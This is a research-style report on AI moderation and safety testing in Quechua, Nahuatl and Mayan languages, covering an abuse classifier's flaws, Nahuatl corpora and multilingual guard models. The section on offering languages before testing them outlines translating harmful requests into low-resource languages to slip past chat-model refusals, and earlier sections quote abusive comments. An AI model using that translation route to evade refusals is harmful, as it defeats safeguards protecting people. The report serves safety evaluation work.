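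Meta employees have complained about the change, telling the Guardian that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules, and that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations.

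Both sides may be right, because an average over all languages can improve while a small language gets worse. If Quechua made up one in 10,000 of the posts reviewed, and the error rate for those posts rose from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.004 percentage points. The precision figure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the same limitation because it is global.

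The loss of outside vendors could affect moderation in Quechua more than in Spanish, because vendors employed the Quechua-speaking moderators the study describes. Meta says people will still write the rules, train the systems and decide the most serious cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It does not say whether any of these people will read Quechua.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research toward industry-wide guidance on how platforms can use large language models for moderation while protecting free expression and reducing harm. Elswah and colleagues have already proposed requiring platforms to tell users whether a person or a program moderated their post, whether the program was trained in the post's language, which rule the post broke and how to appeal. A Quechua speaker could then learn from a removal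 notice whether Meta's 98% includes Quechua.

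## Measuring abuse of Quechua-speaking women with a classifier

Moderators and users can report that abuse in Quechua stays online, but they cannot tell how common it is. Thakur tried to measure this by running a classifier on 28,625 comments that six Quechua-speaking women had received on TikTok and YouTube. The classifier flagged 15.3% of all the comments, and 5.9% of the Spanish and English ones under a stricter rule, but neither figure is an estimate of how much abuse the women receive.

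### The comments and the training data

Five of the women have between 30,000 and 700,000 followers on TikTok, and one has more than a million on YouTube. They are among the best-known women who make videos about Quechua language, music and food, so their experience may differ from that of smaller creators. For each account, Thakur collected the most recent comments (up to 1,000 per video) on the most viewed videos of 2025 (up to 500). He kept only the text of the comments, without emojis or animated images, and did not collect the videos, so the classifier judged each comment without the context of the video.

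Thakur built the classifier from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in about 100 languages. He fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples to sort comments into six categories of abuse and a neutral one. The examples came from two collections in English and Spanish and included no Quechua.

One of them, HatEval, has 19,600 tweets about women and immigrants. Basile, Bosco and colleagues found many of the tweets by searching for insults and other keywords (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019). One of the most frequent Spanish keywords was *callate* ("shut up"). Thakur's model later flagged a comment that read only "Shut up!" as a threat, so the model may have learned to react to the phrase itself. The expert annotators spoke British English and Castilian Spanish, and may have judged some expressions differently from people in the Andes.

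The other collection is about sexism. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) counts a tweet as sexist even if it only describes or criticises sexist behaviour, so a model trained on these labels could flag a comment defending one of the women. A tweet can also belong to several categories, whereas Thakur's model gives each comment a single label. His model therefore cannot count comments that combine racism and sexism, which are the subject of his study.

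### Validation scores

Thakur tested the model on 1,233 labelled validation comments, which presumably came from the same two collections.

| Category | Comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 712 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Misogynistic threats | 275 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Stereotyping and dominance | 86 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Ideological inequality | 65 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
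| Objectification | 42 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sexual harassment | 32 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech | 21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

"Ideological inequality" covers comments that deny inequality between the sexes or present men as the victims. The model's accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a program that labelled everything neutral. The model's macro F1, the unweighted average of the seven F1 scores, was only 0.48, because it did badly on every category except the two largest.

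The model was better at distinguishing abusive comments from neutral ones than at identifying the type of abuse. It gave some abuse label to about 84% of the 521 abusive comments (calculated from the table), though often the wrong one. It also labeled 28% of the neutral comments as abusive.

### Why the share fell from 15.3% to 5.9%

About 30.5% of the collected comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua. Thakur thought the model unlikely to work well on these, so he made a second, more cautious count that excluded them and accepted a flag only if the model gave its chosen category a probability of at least 0.7. The Quechua row in the table is calculated from his totals.

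| | Both platforms | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 28,625 | 24,114 | 4,511 |
| Flagged | 4,366 (15.3%) | 3,895 (16.2%) | 471 (10.4%) |
| Quechua comments | 8,746 (30.5%) | 8,435 (35.0%) | 311 (6.9%) |
| Spanish and English comments | 19,879 | 15,679 | 4,200 |
| Flagged at 0.7 or more | 1,169 (5.9%) | 1,059 (6.8%) | 110 (2.6%) |

Thakur changed the languages and the threshold at the same time, and the published totals do not separate the two effects. The 5.9% therefore cannot be read as the first figure corrected for Quechua comments flagged by mistake. The second count has 3,197 fewer flags. If all of those were on Quechua comments, the model had flagged 37% of the Quechua comments. If none were, it had flagged no Quechua comments and 22% of the Spanish and English ones. A count of the Spanish and English comments flagged at any probability would show how much each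 change contributed.

The stricter threshold also removed every comment flagged as objectification (357 in the first count), hate speech (96) or sexual harassment (12). Judging by the totals, Thakur counted Spanish and English comments whose flags fell below this threshold as neutral, so the "neutral" 94.1% includes comments that the model rated as probably abusive.

Neither count gives a usable estimate of abuse in the 8,746 Quechua comments. The first includes them but relies on a model with no labelled Quechua examples, and the second leaves them out.

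They also complicate the comparison between platforms, since Quechua makes up 35% of the TikTok comments but only 7% of the YouTube ones. If the model flagged 9% of Spanish and English comments and 30% of Quechua comments on both platforms, it would flag about 16% of all comments on TikTok and 10% on YouTube. Those are almost exactly the actual rates, so the gap could arise without any difference between the platforms within either language group. The share of Quechua comments cannot explain the gap in the second count, which has none. But all the YouTube comments come from one woman's account, so that gap may reflect her audience rather than the platform. Thakur warns against drawing firm conclusions about the platforms without a larger sample.

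### From flags to prevalence

The prevalence of abuse is the share of comments that are really abusive. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against estimating it by counting the items a classifier scores above a threshold. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a score of 0.7 does not mean the model is right 70% of the time. A classifier may also make different errors on new text than on the text it learned from.

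Thakur's own numbers show that this happened. In validation, the model wrongly flagged 28% of neutral comments. At that rate, it would have flagged about 8,000 of the 28,625 comments even if none had been abusive, but it flagged only 4,366.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they correct for it with a formula that UC Davis gives in this form:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

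Here sensitivity is the model's recall for abuse of any kind (0.84 in validation) and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone (0.72). For the first count, this gives:

(0.153 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.72 − 1) = −0.127 / 0.56 ≈ −0.23

A prevalence of minus 23% is impossible. Some estimation methods would round it to zero, which would also be wrong, because Thakur quotes examples of abuse. It is reasonable to conclude that the validation error rates do not apply to these comments. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025), a review of Covid antibody studies, cautions that statistical methods often cannot correct an estimate when the validation sample differs from the population studied.

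The two sets of comments probably differ a great deal, though their shares of abuse are similar. Basile and colleagues deliberately raised the share of hateful tweets from about 10% in their labelled data to about 42%, and 42% of Thakur's validation comments were abusive. Many of the tweets came from keyword searches, so even the harmless ones often contain insults or arguments about women, which makes them much harder to recognise as harmless than a greeting under a cooking video.

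The true rate of wrong flags is therefore unknown, and the estimated prevalence of abuse depends heavily on it. If the model still caught 84% of abusive comments and never flagged a harmless one, about 18% of the comments would be abusive. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless comments, the figure would be 7%, and if it wrongly flagged 15%, less than 1%. If it caught less of the abuse than in validation, as seems likely in Quechua, all these figures would be higher. The 5.9% figure is also hard to correct, because Thakur gives no validation scores for the 0.7 threshold.

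### Questions about where a woman lives

Both headline figures also depend on one category, misogynistic threats, which accounts for 82% of the flags in the first count and 96% in the second. Thakur defines this category as aggressive language towards women, including direct or indirect threats of non-sexual violence. But most of the comments the model put in it asked where the woman lived or where she was, as in "Hello dear (name), where do you live now?"

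Thakur interprets these questions as attempts by strangers to meet her. Some may be, and a woman who gets hundreds of them has good reason to feel watched. Others may come from fans asking which region she is from or where she will perform next. If more than half of the 1,119 threats in the second count were harmless questions of this kind, the flagged share would fall from 5.9% to about 3% or less. Readers would have to judge each comment individually, ideally alongside the video and the commenter's other messages.

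Some of the flags for stereotyping are also doubtful. One flagged comment told a creator that she seemed sad and should take a break from making videos. That may be rude, but someone could just as naturally write it to a man.

### Abuse tied to race, gender and language

The study is much stronger as evidence of the kinds of abuse the women receive. Thakur found abusive comments on all six accounts, and many of his examples are recognizable as abuse without a classifier. He gives them only in English translation to protect the women and the commenters.

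One Spanish comment asked, "Is this little Indian woman crazy?" and added that she spoke very badly, insulting her as an Indigenous person, a woman and a speaker. Another told a woman that she looked poor and that, coming from the mountains, she looked like Tarzan. Others were about the women's bodies and had nothing to do with the videos. One of these said that "that old woman really got ugly".

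The Quechua examples include violent sexual abuse ("Suck this and choke on it") and the insult about a dog's mouth, which is specific to Quechua. Another example is "I am going to gaze at your little eyes." Thakur groups it with sexual harassment, but it could be read as a compliment, and a reader would need to know Quechua and the context to judge how threatening it is.

Some of the hostility comes from other Quechua people. A language activist told Thakur about a woman whose critics said she did not represent Quechua women because she had short hair and her *pollera*, the traditional skirt, was too short. Outsiders mock the women for speaking Quechua at all. Thakur argues that using the language in public makes them more visible targets for both groups.

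These examples show that such abuse exists and that some of it is in languages other than Spanish. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that speaking Quechua makes a woman more likely to be abused. Comparing the abuse on a woman's Quechua videos with the abuse on her Spanish ones would be a fairly simple test, since her appearance and most of her audience would stay the same.

### Comments that were already gone

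Thakur could collect only comments still online. The dataset therefore excludes comments that TikTok or YouTube had removed for breaking their rules, and those that the women had deleted or blocked with word filters. It probably understates how much abuse people wrote, by an unknown amount.

The missing comments could also distort a comparison between languages. Suppose a woman receives 1,000 comments in Spanish, 100 of them abusive, and 1,000 in Quechua, 50 of them abusive. If the platform removes 60 of the abusive Spanish comments and none of the Quechua ones, a researcher who collects the comments later will find abuse in 40 of 940 Spanish comments (4.3%) and 50 of 1,000 Quechua comments (5%). Quechua speakers would seem more abusive, although they wrote half as many abusive comments. The remaining comments show what visitors to the page can read, but not what the platform has removed.

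The model flagged only 12 comments as sexual harassment, and Thakur says the reason is unclear. Part of the reason may be that the platforms had deleted the worst comments, but the model had also missed more than 60% of the sexual harassment in validation. Researchers could estimate removals by saving new comments every few minutes and checking later which had disappeared, though they would still miss comments that a filter blocked before publication.

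### What a labelled sample would add

*Machines Do See Color* (Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2024), a study of racism in Ecuador, included the check that the Quechua study lacks. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa on about 3,700 Spanish tweets about Ecuador's Indigenous people, which trained coders had labelled using definitions of racism specific to the country. They also trained the model to recognise local insults such as *longo*, which it had previously processed only as the Portuguese word for "long". Its macro F1 was about 0.85, but the task was simpler than Thakur's because it had only three categories.

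They then ran the model on tweets from the 2019 Indigenous protests and labelled a sample of its results by hand. Of the 260 tweets that the model had flagged as racist, 61 were not racist, and of the 215 that it had passed as harmless, one was racist. The model flagged 5.2% of the protest tweets, and correcting that share with the sample's error rates for each category gives about 4.2%. This estimate is rough because the rate of missed cases depends on a single tweet, but it uses error rates measured on the protest tweets themselves. The tweets were in Spanish, so the estimate does not apply to text in Quechua or Kichwa.

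Quechua speakers could label a random sample of the Quechua comments instead of relying on the classifier. If they labelled 500 of the 8,746 and found 50 abusive, the estimated prevalence among the comments still online would be about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 13%. Wu and Resnick note that researchers can save labelling effort by using a classifier's scores to choose which items to label, for example by taking equal numbers from each range of scores. That could work for the Spanish comments, but the Quechua scores may have so little to do with abuse that a simple random sample would work as well.

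The annotators should include women who speak the varieties in the comments, and at least two annotators should label each comment. They could mark race, gender and language separately, so one comment can count under all three, and record whether it mixes Quechua with Spanish. The 50 abusive comments would be too few to train a classifier, but they would give a rough first measure of how much Quechua abuse an existing classifier misses.

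## Nahuatl and Mayan languages: text collections and missing safety tests

Researchers have published collections of text in Nahuatl and the Mayan languages, much of it religious, and companies have released translation tools for them. A search of English-language research found no set of abusive comments in any of these languages and no test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests in them. For Quechua, Thakur had no labelled abuse to train his classifier on, but he collected thousands of real comments that speakers could label.

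### The π-YALLI corpus

A corpus is a collection of text used to study a language or train software in it. The best documented one for Nahuatl is π-YALLI. A team from Avignon University in France and the Universidad Veracruzana in Mexico compiled it by hand with independent researchers, according to *PI-YALLI nawatlahtolkorpus*, the Laboratoire Informatique d'Avignon web page where anyone can download it. Version 1.8 had about 6.12 million words, and version 1.10 has 6.63 million. The breakdown below comes from *Two New Context-Free Nahuatl Grammars for Automatic Corpora Expansion* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2025).

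| Type of text | Documents | Words | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 31 | 3,311,474 | 50.0% |
| Literature | 138 | 1,018,669 | 15.4% |
| History | 56 | 705,790 | 10.6% |
| Education | 98 | 502,392 | 7.6% |
| Linguistics | 13 | 402,364 | 6.1% |
| Law | 26 | 352,563 | 5.3% |
| Wikipedia | 4,298 | 194,292 | 2.9% |
| Medicine | 4 | 14,250 | 0.2% |
| Eight other topics | 82 | 127,820 | 1.9% |

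Half of the words in the corpus come from 31 religious documents, and 47 of the 56 historical documents are in Classical Nahuatl, the older written language. The corpus has no category for social media posts or private messages. If a program were trained on this corpus, its training data would include a lot of scripture and very little of how people in Puebla or Veracruz write to each other today.

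The corpus covers 25 varieties of Nahuatl unevenly. *Classifying several dialectal Nawatl varieties* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) excludes documents that mix many varieties and keeps the 18 varieties with the most text. Two varieties from the Huasteca region, in the northeast of the Nahuatl-speaking area, account for 46% of the roughly 325,000 remaining sentences. The central Puebla variety has 1,090 sentences, or 0.3%.

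These differences affect meaning as well as form. "Man" can be *tlakatl*, *tagat* or *lakal*. In the western varieties *niman* can mean "truly", while in others it means "then" or "therefore". A moderator who knows only one variety, or a program built for only one, can misread an ordinary word in another.

Large chat models learn from far more text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), more than two million for every word in π-YALLI. One Nahuatl word can express what takes five or six in other languages, but even if each counted as six, the ratio would be almost 400,000 to one. The team considers π-YALLI too small even to train a model like BERT from scratch, which by one estimate takes 10 to 100 million words.

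### Unifying the spellings

The team converts the many spellings in π-YALLI into one system before training a program on it. *A symbolic Perl algorithm for the unification of Nahuatl word spellings* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) lists about 35 rules for this. One rule replaces *hu* before a vowel with *w*. Others replace *c* with *k* or *s*, depending on the next letter, or remove accents and double vowels.

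The team lists six forms of the word for "woman": *cihuatl*, *siuatl*, *siwat*, *siual*, *sowatl* and *souatl*. The rules reduce these to four by turning the first two into *siwatl* and the last two into *sowatl*. The remaining four differ in pronunciation as well as spelling, so a filter would still need to list each of them.

Unified spelling would make a list of Nahuatl insults shorter and easier to maintain. But Nahuatl speakers also mix in Spanish, so a platform would have to apply the same spelling rules to its list of Spanish insults. The rules turn *cochino* ("pig", also an insult) into *kochino*, which an unchanged Spanish list would miss.

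### Generated sentences and repeated text

The team has also tried to enlarge the corpus without finding new documents. *A First Context-Free Grammar Applied to Nawatl Corpora Augmentation* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of rules for combining words into sentences. For example, a rule might form a noun phrase from an adjective, a possessive such as "my" and a noun. A computer produces every combination the rules allow. A filter then matches living things with verbs for what living things do, which removes combinations such as a fruit that dreams and leaves 807,093 sentences.

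The second grammar puts the verb first, as Nahuatl speakers usually do, and has a larger vocabulary. It could produce more than a trillion sentences, most of them nearly identical, so the team generated about 1.96 million and grouped them into paragraphs.

A third method is to copy the corpus. *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes programs trained on up to 30 identical copies. Developers of large models usually remove repeated text because a model may memorise it, but the researchers suspected that repetition might help a small program by exposing it to rare words more often.

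They judged all these methods with one test. A program reads a Nahuatl sentence and ranks five others by how close they are to it in meaning. One sentence says that a novel is based on the love of a young couple. The closest of its five candidates is about a story of love between a girl and a boy, and the most distant says it is better to die young than to fall in love. A bilingual speaker translated 30 such sets from Spanish into Central Nahuatl. The score, Kendall's tau, compares the program's ranking with one made by people. Without ties, it is:

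τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. A score of 0.54 means the program put 77% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team trained FastText and Word2Vec, which are far simpler than a chat model. Both programs give each word a fixed list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

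| Change | Program | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified spelling | FastText | 0.373 | 0.487 |
| Sentences from the first grammar | FastText | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Sentences from the second grammar | FastText | 0.493 | 0.540 |
| 10 copies of the corpus | FastText | 0.459 | 0.495 |
| 22 copies of the corpus | Word2Vec | 0.357 | 0.483 |

On the same test in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.693 and Claude 3.7 scored 0.607. FastText with the first grammar's sentences came third at 0.527, ahead of DeepSeek V3 (0.513), Grok 3 (0.487), Copilot (0.473), Mistral Large (0.387), ChatGPT-4 mini (0.367) and Llama 3.1 (0.233). Developers have since released much stronger chat models, so this ranking is out of date, but it shows that a program trained on a small corpus could beat several commercial products at comparing Nahuatl sentences.

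The gains from generated sentences are less certain. Thirty sets of five sentences make only 300 pairs, so a rise from 0.513 to 0.527 means about two more pairs in the right order, and a rise from 0.493 to 0.540 means about seven. The grammar scores are also the best of several runs, while the scores for copying are averages. FastText's starting score on the corpus ranges from 0.459 to 0.513 across the three studies, a spread larger than the gain from either grammar.

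The gain from unified spelling is larger, but the team also removed four very common words, including *iwan* ("and"), which may explain part of the gain. For copying, they chose the number of copies that scored best on the same 30 sets they used to report the result, which tends to inflate the score. Even so, the Word2Vec improvement is too large and consistent to dismiss.

### Why generated sentences contain no threats

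None of these methods produces examples of abuse. The first grammar has 26 nouns, including words for grandfather, raccoon, mermaid and the stew *pozole*, and 16 verbs, including "listen", "wash", "love" and "make happy". Typical results are "Now grandfather never listens enough" and "Now lady doesn't bury several ones".

"Bury" is the most menacing verb on the list, but neither grammar can generate a threat such as "I will bury you," or any other sentence about what the speaker will do to the reader. Both grammars are limited to the present tense, and neither includes *mitz-*, the Nahuatl prefix for "you" as the object of a verb.

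A researcher could add *mitz-*, the future tense and a list of insults, and the computer would produce thousands of abusive sentences, all built from insults the researcher already knew. A classifier trained on them would learn little more than that list. It would not learn how people in Hidalgo insult each other, how they misspell the words, or when friends use them as a joke. Generated sentences could help a program learn Nahuatl grammar before it is trained on abuse, but the labelled examples would still have to come from speakers.

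Making 30 copies of a corpus does not help either, because the copies add no new sentences. The religious and historical texts in π-YALLI probably describe plenty of violence, but nobody has labelled it. A classifier also learns little about threats to a neighbour from an account of a battle.

### Smaller collections of everyday Nahuatl

Some recent Nahuatl collections are closer to what people say and write every day. Kaltepetlahtol's *Daily Expressions in Highland Puebla Nahuatl* (2026) contains more than 1,000 common phrases, with labels showing where speakers mix languages. Kaltepetlahtol's *Tetelancingo Nahuatl* (2025) has 953 megabytes of recordings from western Puebla, with transcripts and translations. One of its purposes is to train programs to identify the language of each word, which abuse detection in mixed-language text also requires. In March 2026, Common Voice (2026), Mozilla's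 speech-collection project, released 12 megabytes of people reading aloud in the Nahuatl of the same region.

*Axolotl*, which Mexico's national university released in 2017, pairs Nahuatl texts with Spanish ones, though most are historical. *Py-Elotl* (2025) offers free software for standardising spelling and analysing words in Nahuatl and several other languages of Mexico. None of these collections is described as having labels for insults or threats. The phrase collection would be a good source of everyday sentences for testing whether a filter wrongly flags harmless text.

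### Products and data for Mayan languages

Google added Q'eqchi', Mam, Yucatec Maya and Eastern Huasteca Nahuatl to Google Translate in June 2024. It did not add K'iche', one of the largest Mayan languages. Slides by Agorantic (2025), the Avignon research programme that helps fund π-YALLI, list the Nahuatl translator as a beta version.

Meta's work covers more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents translation models for more than 1,600 languages, with human-translated data in K'iche', Q'eqchi', Mam, Yucatec Maya and several varieties of Nahuatl. Meta's 2023 speech recognition models also cover K'iche', Q'eqchi' and Mam, and were trained on these languages largely with recordings of the New Testament.

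Translations can still be poor when a language has data. Alastruey and colleagues included Mam, Yucatec Maya and Tseltal in an experiment on 20 languages that their model handled badly. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a human translation. Translations from these 20 languages into English averaged 29.9, compared with 48.4 for five languages with more data. Additional training and a store of example translations raised the average for the 20 languages to 36.7. In a separate test, human judges gave most translations from Spanish into Tsotsil the lowest possible mark.

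Developers must add a language to a machine translator before people can use it, but a chat assistant will attempt to answer a question typed in K'iche' without that step. Lucas and colleagues found that the chat models of 2024 did this very badly. Newer models probably do better, but users cannot easily tell by how much.

### The search for safety tests

The nearest results to a safety test in Nahuatl or a Mayan language all fall short of one.

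| What a safety test would need | Nearest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hate speech | *MexHat*, about 1,000 video clips | The clips are in Mexican Spanish |
| Human toxicity labels | *MuTox*, speech in 30 languages | None is Indigenous to the Americas |
| A list of toxic words | *No Language Left Behind*, 200 languages | No Nahuatl or Mayan language |
| A tested abuse filter | OmniTOX, 1,600 languages | Tested in only 30, the rest "unvalidated" |
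| A refusal test | GPT-4 in Guarani, 2023 | No equivalent in Nahuatl or a Mayan language |

*MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) sorts its clips into hate speech, offensive content and neither. Such data could help detect Spanish insults against Nahuatl speakers, which are probably common, but not insults in Nahuatl. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) contains human-labeled speech clips in languages such as Spanish, Swahili and Vietnamese.

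The word lists that Meta published with *No Language Left Behind* (2022) include Guarani and Ayacucho Quechua, so the gap is wider for Nahuatl and the Mayan languages. Alastruey and colleagues built the abuse filter OmniTOX for *Omnilingual MT* and tested it on the languages of *MuTox*.

Lucas and colleagues scored chat models' answers in Nahuatl and K'iche' for offensive content. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a safety test of a chat model in these languages, but it did not measure how often the models refuse dangerous requests. The search for this report mainly covered research papers in English, so it may have missed a small labelled dataset in a thesis from a Mexican or Guatemalan university. Companies may also have unpublished word lists or tests.

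### Offering a language before testing it

Companies offer translation in Mam or Huasteca Nahuatl without any published evidence of how their safety systems perform in those languages. Someone who knows only Spanish can use these tools to translate a harmful request into Mam, send it to a chat model and translate the answer back. Yong and colleagues used machine translation to produce the Guarani requests they sent to GPT-4.

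If a company reviews Q'eqchi' posts in Spanish translation, as one already does with some Quechua posts, the translation can also weaken moderation by dropping insults. Alastruey and colleagues call this deleted toxicity, but they measured only insults that the translator adds, because in their experience users find those worse. Deleted insults are at least as serious for a moderator.

In a test for insults added during translation, OmniTOX flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations on average across 207 languages. That low rate is reassuring only for languages where OmniTOX works, because in others it would find few insults whether or not the translator had added any. The test also could not have revealed deleted insults, because the original sentences were all harmless.

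Withholding a service until someone has tested it also harms speakers. People who speak little Spanish would still have to rely on relatives or scarce interpreters to read a form or a warning, and those who speak it well would have another reason to use it. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues observe that Nahuatl speakers from different regions already tend to switch to Spanish with each other, which contributes to Nahuatl's decline. They argue that tools for processing the varieties would let people access more information without giving up their own variety. The wait may also be indefinite, since companies have little reason to pay for safety tests in a language they do not offer.

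How much speakers lose when a translation service is withheld depends on how well it works. In the human evaluation of Meta's models, translations from languages with more data into those with less averaged 2.99 out of 5, up from 1.61 for the best earlier systems. Alastruey and colleagues describe the overall improvement as a change from "useless" to "useful" for many language pairs. Withholding a useful translator is a real loss for speakers, but they lose very little without one whose Tsotsil translations mostly get the lowest mark, and releasing such a translator could mislead them.

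The uses also carry different risks. A Mam speaker reading a translated news article can often spot and ignore a sentence that makes no sense, but a patient may not notice that a dose has been mistranslated. It is therefore reasonable to release a translator of fair quality for general reading, with a clear warning, but to require tests before a hospital or moderation team relies on it. Blocking a language in chat assistants would be crude, because it would also stop people from asking harmless questions. Developers could instead test refusals in the languages people already use and publish the results, including how often the model failed to understand.

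A shortage of speakers is a weak reason for not running safety tests. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues recruited 27 native Nahuatl speakers from several regions for an earlier test of word meanings. A group that size could label several hundred comments, or write harmful and harmless requests in their own varieties of Nahuatl. Meta has already commissioned translations into Mam and Q'eqchi', so it could also pay speakers to write and label insults in those languages.

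## Safety filters that claim to cover a hundred languages

Several developers offer safety filters for far more languages than have labelled abuse data. According to their developers, the guard model CREST supports 100 languages, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 119 and Meta's OmniTOX 1,600. The published tests of these filters list no Indigenous language of the Americas.

### How a filter reaches languages without labelled data

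Developers usually start with English messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and translate them by machine. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe translating their data into 15 more languages and checking samples by hand. Each translation keeps the original's label, so the Thai translation of an unsafe English request also counts as unsafe.

Many filters also rely on a multilingual encoder, a language model that turns a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers. CREST uses the encoder XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, as does Thakur's classifier for comments to Quechua-speaking women. XLM-R learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages and uses one vocabulary of about 250,000 words and word pieces for all of them. Sentences that mean the same thing tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages.

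Cross-lingual transfer depends on the encoder giving similar numbers to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. A classifier that has learned to flag a Spanish threat will also flag the Galician version if the encoder gives both nearly the same numbers, even without any Galician training examples. If the encoder has never processed Galician text, the numbers may have little to do with the meaning.

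A "supported" language can be one with labelled examples or merely one that the encoder has processed. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares toxicity classifiers, and lists one with 102 supported languages and another with nine, both built on multilingual encoders. The first was trained on the Jigsaw comments, whose training labels are in English according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026), so its 102 languages presumably come from its encoder. The second classifier's nine languages are exactly those of its labelled data.

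### CREST step by step

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, chose their training languages by measuring which languages get similar numbers from XLM-R. They first translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages, using GPT-4.1 for most of the low-resource ones. XLM-R turned each sentence into a list of numbers, *e*, and they averaged these lists to get one point, *μ*, for each language:

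μ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

A clustering program then sorted the 100 points into eight groups of nearby languages. The groups only partly follow language families. Uzbek and Uyghur ended up with Russian and Polish, while the related language Turkish ended up with Arabic and Hebrew.

Bansal and Mishra picked 13 well-resourced languages, with at least one from every group: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They translated about 30,000 labelled English messages into the other 12 and trained XLM-R on the result, adding a small layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". CREST has no separate output for languages it does not cover, so it also labels a Quechua message "safe" or "unsafe".

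Bansal and Mishra then tested CREST on six sets of requests in 11 languages left out of its training. The larger of its two versions had an average F1 of 0.863 in English. In the other languages, its average ranged from 0.826 in Icelandic to 0.863 in Javanese. They attribute the problems with Icelandic to its complex word forms, which XLM-R's vocabulary breaks into many pieces. Quechua, Guarani and Nahuatl also have complex word forms.

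Transfer worked better within a group than between groups. On languages of the Indian group, a model trained only on Hindi scored 0.863 and one trained only on Chinese scored 0.827. Labelled examples in the target language added little. On Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 0.861 and a model trained on Sindhi scored 0.856. But the Sindhi training data had also been machine-translated from English, so the comparison does not show how much examples written by Sindhi speakers would have helped.

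### What the CREST scores leave out

Four of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a filter that labelled everything unsafe would get a perfect F1 of 1 on each of them. On a fifth set, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same filter would score 0.67. The larger CREST model scored 0.686 on that set in Thai, and the smaller one 0.624. If half of the requests in the sixth set are harmful, the filter that labelled everything unsafe would average 0.89 over all six sets, higher than CREST's 0.863 in English.

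The averages therefore barely measure over-removal. The sixth set, which comes from the same collection as the training data, is more informative because it includes harmless messages. On that set, the larger CREST scored 0.852 in English, 0.783 in Hausa and 0.780 in Icelandic, so scores drop more in some untrained languages than the averages suggest.

The tests in languages other than English were also machine translations, so they measure how CREST handles translated English requests, which may differ greatly from what a Hausa speaker would write. On a further set of questions about local cultural sensitivities, all labelled harmful, the larger CREST had a much lower F1 of 0.568, which means it caught only about 40% of them. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that machine translation limits their results and that this set exposes a weakness.

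### Listed, trained and tested

CREST takes its 100 languages from XLM-R. The published table of groups lists just over 90 of them, including Breton, Yiddish and Sanskrit, but not Quechua, Guarani, Aymara, Nahuatl or any Mayan language. This is another reason to distrust the flags on Quechua comments in Thakur's study, because his classifier's encoder had probably learned little or no Quechua.

PolyGuard, a guard model from 2025, covers 17 languages. Published evaluations identify 14 of them, all widely used, such as Spanish, Hindi and Korean. Bansal and Mishra describe its training data as covering high-resource languages, which would mean that the other three languages do not belong to any of the five groups in the table either.

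In the table, "trained" means that the developers used safety labels in the language, and "tested" means that they published results for it.

| Filter | Languages claimed | Quechua, Guarani, Aymara, Nahuatl or Mayan: listed | Trained | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST (with XLM-R) | 100 | None among those named | None | None named |
| PolyGuard | 17 | None among those named | None named | None named |
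| Qwen3Guard | 119 | Unconfirmed | None named | None named |
| OmniTOX | 1,600 | Probably several | None | None |

OmniTOX is listed as "probably several" because Meta built it for a translation project with data in all five groups. However, none of the 30 languages in OmniTOX's labelled data belongs to those groups.

Even if Qwen3Guard's list of supported languages were confirmed to include an Indigenous language, that would be little evidence that the filter works well in it. Thirteen languages make up about 95% of its safety training data, and Chinese and English alone make up almost half. Spanish, which most Indigenous people in Latin America share with their neighbours, makes up 2.7%.

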